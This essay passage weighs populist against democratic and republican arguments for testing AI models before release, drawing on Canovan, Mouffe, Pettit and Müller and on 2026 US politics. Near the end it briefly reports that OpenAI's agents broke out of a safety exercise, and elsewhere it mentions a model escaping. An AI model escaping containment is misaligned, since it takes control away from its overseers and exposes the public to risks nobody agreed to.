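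The hacking incidents of 2026, which Hawley held a hearing about, gave campaigners something to count when measuring progress. But incident counts are a poor substitute for road deaths, because a drop in reported incidents might mean either that AI had become safer or that companies had become more secretive.

The evidence on whether other causes will crowd out AI safety is mixed, because influence has run in both directions. In April Transformer called safety "a very junior partner" in the anti-AI coalition and noted that Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for deepfakes and electricity costs. Yet Sanders, who first focused on billionaires and data centers, met Yudkowsky and Soares in February and had taken up the safety camp's central demand by September. He chose Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the researcher Ajeya Cotra to speak at his Senate briefing, according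 to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

Critics accused Humans First of astroturfing within weeks of its launch, and the accusation probably helped to break up the group's alliance of left and right. But safety advocates would have faced the accusation even without a movement. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025, before Humans First existed, Sacks was already blaming safety advocates' donors for the public's hostility to AI. Transformer found the criticism mostly on X and in private conversations in Washington, and there is little evidence that it made legislators take voters' anger less seriously.

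After the attacks of April 2026, a White House adviser blamed "doomers" in general, much as Leicht had feared, but the White House still set up its voluntary review of new models two months later. There could also still be a positive radical flank effect, in which moderates gain from having radicals beside them. This would happen if the new Congress passed a testing law because its members preferred it to Sanders's ban.

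## Does populist framing strengthen or weaken the democratic case for safety rules?

Populist framing can push safety rules onto the political agenda, but it does little to justify them. The best democratic argument for the rules is that AI companies expose people to serious risks without giving them a say. That argument doesn't require claiming that the people are virtuous or that the elite is contemptuous, and politicians who add these claims make it easier to refute.

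### The democratic case without populism

In December 2018 some residents of Chandler, Arizona, were slashing the tires of Google's self-driving cars, throwing rocks at them and waving guns. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) opens with this case. The residents feared that the trials were making their streets unsafe, and a car had nearly hit one man's ten-year-old son. Waving guns was indefensible, but the complaint was reasonable, because pedestrians never accept the risks of a driverless taxi as its passengers do when they get in.

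Nearly everyone faces risks from advanced AI that they did not choose, as pedestrians do from cars. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's software, the patients suffer whether or not they have ever used a chatbot. People who face such serious risks are entitled to a say, but the company can't ask each of them for permission, and if it had to, a single refusal would block the model's release. Democracies therefore make the decision collectively. A legislature decides how much risk is acceptable, an agency applies the decision, courts hear complaints, and voters can later replace the legislators.

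They are not entitled to a particular answer. Congress could hold hearings, weigh the benefits of AI and decide against testing. But it has hardly made that choice by passing no law, though an opponent of regulation might say it has. Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote on their testing bill in 2026.

National borders are a harder problem. A patient in Nairobi may face the same risk from an American model as a patient in Chicago, but cannot vote for Congress. Even excellent American rules would leave most of the world without a say, which gives supporters of democracy a reason to want an international treaty as well.

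Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) makes this case forcefully without populism. It says of the AI race that "ordinary people have been drafted into that race without their consent", and it asks who decides what AI is for and who pays. It defends the original Luddites as skilled workers who objected to the factory owners' control over the new machines, not to the machines themselves. The essay sharply criticizes corporations and governments that help them, but it doesn't claim that the public has a single will. It also warns that AI could centralize decisions instead of supporting pluralism.

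### An unkept promise

Margaret Canovan (1999), in *Trust the People! Populism and the Two Faces of Democracy*, explained why complaints like this so often turn populist. She argued that democracy has a pragmatic face, as a set of institutions for settling conflicts without violence, and a redemptive face, as a promise that the people will take charge of their own lives. Democracy needs both. Elections distribute power peacefully, but if voters come to see them as mere deal-making, the system loses legitimacy. When practice falls too far short of the promise, populists offer to restore real popular power. Canovan's classic example is the American farmers of the 1890s, who were close to ruin under a government they had helped to elect and concluded that it was serving somebody else.

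AI policy gives Americans similar grounds for suspicion. Nathan Sanders and Schneier cite a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators involved in AI policy. Seven months later, Trump signed his order against state AI laws. A populist appeal can be useful here because it shows officials that many people think their institutions have failed. It also encourages those people to believe they can do something about it. Canovan insists that this belief is no illusion, since people who believe in collective action achieve more than people who retreat into private life.

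Canovan's theory explains populism better than it justifies it. *Populism as a Spectre of Democracy*, a response to her work, questions whether the gap she describes produces populism in particular or radical politics in general. Canovan had partly conceded the point, writing that other kinds of radicalism also flourish in that gap. A broken promise is therefore a reason to demand change, but not a reason to prefer a populist to an ordinary opposition party or a citizens' assembly.

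Canovan also saw that populists who win office disappoint their followers, which prepares the way for the next populists. Safety regulation seems especially likely to disappoint. She accepted that democracy needs professional expertise and institutions that feel remote, and an agency that tests AI models would involve both. Voters who were told that the people would take back control from Silicon Valley would get a regulator that publishes technical reports and approves most of the models it tests.

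### A real choice

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe goes further than Canovan and recommends left-wing populism. In *The affects of democracy*, she argues that Europe's main center-left and center-right parties came to accept that there was no alternative to free-market globalization. Elections then stopped offering a real choice, and politics became a technical matter for experts. Right-wing populists gained because they were often the only ones who said there was an alternative. In *Demonising populists won't work*, Mouffe (2018) argues that condemning their supporters does not work. She wants the left to build a rival populism around equality and social justice.

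The AI debate's version of the "no alternative" argument is that China will build whatever America does not. On this view, the speed of AI development is a fact everyone must adapt to. When Bernie Sanders asks whether Congress should forbid superintelligence, he gives voters a choice that most of the likely presidential candidates would not discuss, and that is a democratic gain whether or not he is right.

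Mouffe's condition is that political opponents be treated as adversaries, whose ideas one fights while accepting their right to defend them, not as enemies to be destroyed. Sanders generally meets this condition, but Geoffrey Miller's talk of traitors does not. Mouffe also sees the adversary as a system rather than a set of wicked individuals. A list of billionaires' net worths is therefore a poor substitute for an account of that system, which she describes as the "configuration of forces" behind free-market policies.

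Her theory fits some parts of safety policy badly. She holds that properly political conflicts have no rational solution. That may be true of conflicts over how much risk a country should accept in return for new medicines, but whether a test can detect a model's ability to attack a power grid is a factual question. People who treat it as a struggle between political camps will tend to get it wrong.

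Mouffe also wants politicians to draw a clear line between "us" and "them", but a testing law will need votes from both parties. She would reply that a populist movement can cut across the division between left and right, as opposition to data centers does. But Republicans who support testing may not want to join a movement for equality and social justice. Hawley can work with Blumenthal partly because neither has to join the other's movement.

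### The kindly master

The complaint that billionaires have too much power has a much older version in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Its best-known modern defender is Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton. In *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, Mounk and Pettit discuss the Roman example of a slave whose kind and gullible master lets him do almost anything. Nobody interferes with him, but he isn't free, because he acts only by his master's permission. Pettit calls the master's power domination. He finds the same objection among the American colonists of the 1760s. Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a hated tax, but declared at the same time that it could impose such taxes whenever it liked, so the colonists were still dominated even after the repeal.

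Voluntary safety commitments resemble that repeal. When Sam Altman pauses some of OpenAI's training, or when executives make promises to Trump that he calls "morally binding", the public is safer only for as long as the companies choose. Pettit would object even if they kept every promise, because he wants a check that somebody else controls. When he began teaching in America, he was shocked by his power over his students' grades, so he told them that anyone who felt unfairly treated could have their work sent to an independent examiner. Testing by an outside agency would provide a similar check on AI models.

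*Digital Domination (2025)* applies republican theory to AI. It argues that algorithms influence people who have little power over them, and that technology executives can now affect elections while moving too fast for governments to hold them accountable. Loss of control fits the theory less neatly, because a company whose model escapes is not imposing its will on anyone. But the company did choose to risk other people's lives, and Maheshwari and Nyholm treat imposing a risk as a possible form of domination in itself.

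Republican political theorists worry about domination by governments as well as by companies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a Roman distinction between *dominium*, domination by private parties, and *imperium*, domination by the state. Measures to prevent one can lead to the other. The department in Sanders's superintelligence bill could forbid a company from building a model, and people who defied the law could go to prison. To avoid dominating anyone, the department would have to publish its reasons and answer to courts that could overrule it.

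Some critics think this problem has no end, because any body strong enough to restrain a master is strong enough to become one. Pettit sets a more modest standard: people should be able to look each other in the eye without reason for fear or deference. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) also treats domination as a matter of degree, so replacing an unchecked company with a well-checked agency can be an improvement even if it isn't perfect. The paper replies to Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who thinks the deeper complaint is about being placed beneath other people. The AI case doesn't depend much on who is right, because both complaints apply when a handful of executives decide for everyone.

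Pettit's argument keeps most of what is persuasive in the populist attack on the technology elite. It would apply even if a company's executives had only good motives, so their motives matter less than populists suppose.

### The sole voice of the people

Jan-Werner Müller rejects the idea that populism is a useful corrective for democracy. The claim to be the people's only true representative shuts out ordinary citizens as well as rival politicians. Müller and Myers's *What is Populism?* cites Nigel Farage, who on the night of the Brexit referendum called the result a victory for "real people". This implied that the 48% who had voted to stay in the European Union were not real people.

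Populists claim to be the people's only representative, so when they lose a vote they have to explain why the people rejected them. Müller's chapter in BBVA OpenMind's *The Rise and Rise of Populism* describes a referendum on refugees that Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, held in October 2016. 98% of those who took part gave the answer Orbán wanted, but turnout was too low for the result to be valid. His government treated those who had stayed at home as a silent majority that supported it.

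This habit endangers safety rules, which have to outlast the politicians who pass them. If senators pass a testing law by calling its opponents enemies of the people, those opponents will be keen to repeal it when they win. Müller also observes that populists with large majorities tend to replace a nonpartisan civil service with their own supporters, arguing that the state belongs to the people. An AI agency staffed this way might approve dangerous models from companies that support the government and block safe models from its critics.

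Most AI populists have not gone this far, and Müller warns against using the word "populist" as an excuse not to listen to someone. He says populists consult the people only to confirm an answer they have already decided on, but the local votes on data centers in November 2026 were genuine, since residents could have voted for the industry, and in Harwood, North Dakota, they did. Müller also counts dismissing protest as the work of foreign agents as a sign of populism. The Washington Examiner column, which criticized the AI populists, did this when it linked opposition to data centers to Chinese influence campaigns.

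Müller also said in 2016 that populists would have little to offer on subjects such as global warming or bioethics, apart from distrust of experts. Populists found plenty to say about AI, which might have looked like a similar subject, by turning a technical question into one about ownership and consent.

Two critics of this approach think the claim to sole representation is the wrong thing to look for. *Competing Populist Manifestos (2026)*, which compares Mouffe with the conservative theorist Patrick Deneen, argues that the content of populists' claims reveals more than their form. Content does matter in AI policy, where Sanders would negotiate with China and Bannon would send Chinese students home. But form shows how a politician will treat people who disagree, whatever the policy. In *The Meaning of Populism* (2019), the philosopher Axel Mueller argues that populist ideology needs only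 two principles about how elections make authority legitimate, with no separate commitment to excluding anyone. If he is right, a politician could be a populist without ever saying that some citizens don't belong, and Müller's warning signs would appear late.

### Corrupt or irrational

Rejecting populism does not make rule by experts democratic. Caramani compares both with party government, in which parties offer different programs, voters choose between them, and a party that breaks its promises or governs badly can lose the next election. Populists undermine this accountability by treating the leader and the people as one, so that the people cannot punish the leader without punishing themselves. Technocrats undermine it by claiming that only experts understand the common good, which implies that voters are not competent to judge them. Both also resent courts and other checks, because they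 see no reason for procedures to obstruct what is good for everybody.

In Caramani's account, populists dismiss their opponents as corrupt, while technocrats dismiss them as irrational. Someone who objects to testing AI models could easily hear both replies, that the AI companies must be paying them and that they don't understand the technology. Neither reply deals with the objection. A safety advocate who gives up populist speeches for private briefings with officials may only be exchanging one way of dismissing opponents for the other.

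Caramani describes ideal types, and real politicians fit them imperfectly. In his account, populists rely on vague appeals instead of precise programs, but Sanders has published bills with detailed conditions, so voters can hold him to specific commitments. Bannon is closer to the populist type when he asks Trump to act by executive order without waiting for Congress.

The parties deserve some of the blame. They cannot hold each other to account over AI if their leading candidates refuse to say what they would do about it. Caramani's model and Mouffe's theory both imply that parties should offer voters rival programs for AI.

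### Agencies and courts

In *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (Social Europe, 2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato argues that a few companies now control the computing power, data and models on which others depend, and that their choices about access and design increasingly work like public rules. In his account, these companies see regulators, independent courts and international agreements as barriers to growth, while populist leaders see them as obstacles to decisive action, and both groups gain when these institutions weaken. He mentions American proposals to weaken independent agencies, enforce competition law less and limit federal oversight of digital platforms.

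The charge fits a populist president allied with technology companies. It fits Sanders and Hawley less well, because their bills would give agencies and courts more power over AI companies. Bannon is harder to classify because he promised the "deconstruction of the administrative state" in 2017, but in 2026 signed a letter asking the government to test and approve the most powerful AI models, work that would require a large, competent staff.

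Hostility to officials can also do damage slowly. Jason Anastasopoulos, who studies public administration at the University of Georgia, told Gultasli in *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos* that populist demands for a smaller bureaucracy and pressure to cut costs could lead governments to replace officials with AI. Such systems predict typical cases well but unusual ones badly, and he argues that decisions about people's rights need a person who can consider the individual case. A revolt against the technology elite could therefore leave government decisions to that elite's products. Replacing an AI testing agency's staff with AI would be especially risky, because the model it most needs to judge carefully may be unlike any it has seen.

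Anastasopoulos also expects AI to widen populism's appeal by threatening skilled and intellectual work. The new supporters might include engineers and lawyers of the kind a testing agency would hire, and they might make the movement friendlier to expertise.

Much depends on what populists say after they attack the companies. Hearing only that billionaires own Washington gives listeners no reason to want a new agency there, but they have a reason to trust the agency if the speaker also explains who would appoint the testers, who would pay them and how a court could overrule them. The experiments in which news of AI job losses lowered trust in democracy suggest that this explanation is worth including, though they did not test it.

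### Three tests of the argument for testing

Suppose three things change in the earlier example of the demand for testing before release, which took plain policy, conflict-of-interest and populist forms. Public support for testing falls to 40%, the company turns out to be honest and careful, and a nurse at a public hospital opposes testing because a delay would keep a new diagnostic tool from her patients.

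| Argument | Support falls to 40% | The company is trustworthy | The nurse objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | Survives | Mostly survives | Survives if the evidence is good enough |
| Conflict of interest | Survives | Weakened | Survives, but applies to the agency too |
| Populist | Fails | Loses the claim of contempt | Fails |

A model's ability to find flaws in hospital software and a company's incentive to release early do not change with the polls. If supporters of testing lose the vote in Congress, they should accept the result in a democracy, but they can keep their reasons and try again. If public opinion turns against populists who said that the people had spoken, they must either drop that argument or, like Orbán, claim majority support that no count has shown. This could happen soon, since opinion of AI can move quickly.

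An honest company can still miss a danger. Nobody at OpenAI had to be dishonest for its agents to break out of a safety exercise. Making companies pay for accidents would further weaken the conflict-of-interest argument but not remove it, because the damage from a large enough disaster would exceed any company's assets. If executives are decent people, populists can't accurately claim that those executives despise the public, but they can still object that the public never agreed to the risk.

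The nurse is the most revealing case. Someone who makes the plain policy argument can discuss how long the tests take and how many patients would wait, and might agree to give the agency a deadline. Someone who makes the conflict-of-interest argument has to admit that officials have interests too, since the public will blame them for a disaster but seldom for a cure that arrives late. A right of appeal would help counter that incentive. The populist has no good answer, because the nurse is as decent and hard-working as anyone in the speech. The populist must either deny that she is one of the people or admit that the people do not have a single will.

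### The same words for a bad rule

Populist language can support almost any rule. Here it defends the state-law moratorium, which Hawley, Bannon and Sanders's allies all oppose:

> Decent, hard-working Americans never asked a few officials in Sacramento to decide which AI they may use. Those officials despise them. The people have spoken, and Congress must override these state laws.

A speech that praises the people, accuses the elite of contempt for them and demands action from Congress can argue for AI testing. The same claims would work equally well for a rule that let the president approve only the models of friendly companies, so they give no reason to prefer a good rule to a bad one.

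Both speeches also complain about a lack of consent, but listeners can check this complaint by asking who bears the risk, whether those people can refuse it, and who can overrule the person deciding. When an AI company releases a dangerous model, nearly everyone may bear the risk, they cannot refuse it, and few laws allow anyone to stop the release. An official in Sacramento applies a law that an elected legislature passed, and a court can overrule the official. The complaint is therefore much stronger against the company, though it has some force against California. A Texan whose AI products change because of a California law could not vote for the legislators who wrote it. This is the best democratic argument for replacing state laws with a national one, but it does not support a moratorium that removes the state laws and puts nothing in their place.

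Majority support also carries some democratic weight, even if the majority is not virtuous. If most voters want AI models tested and Congress has never voted on testing, those voters have a fair claim to a vote. But majorities can want bad rules, so the size of a majority does not show that testing is wise or that a particular test would work.
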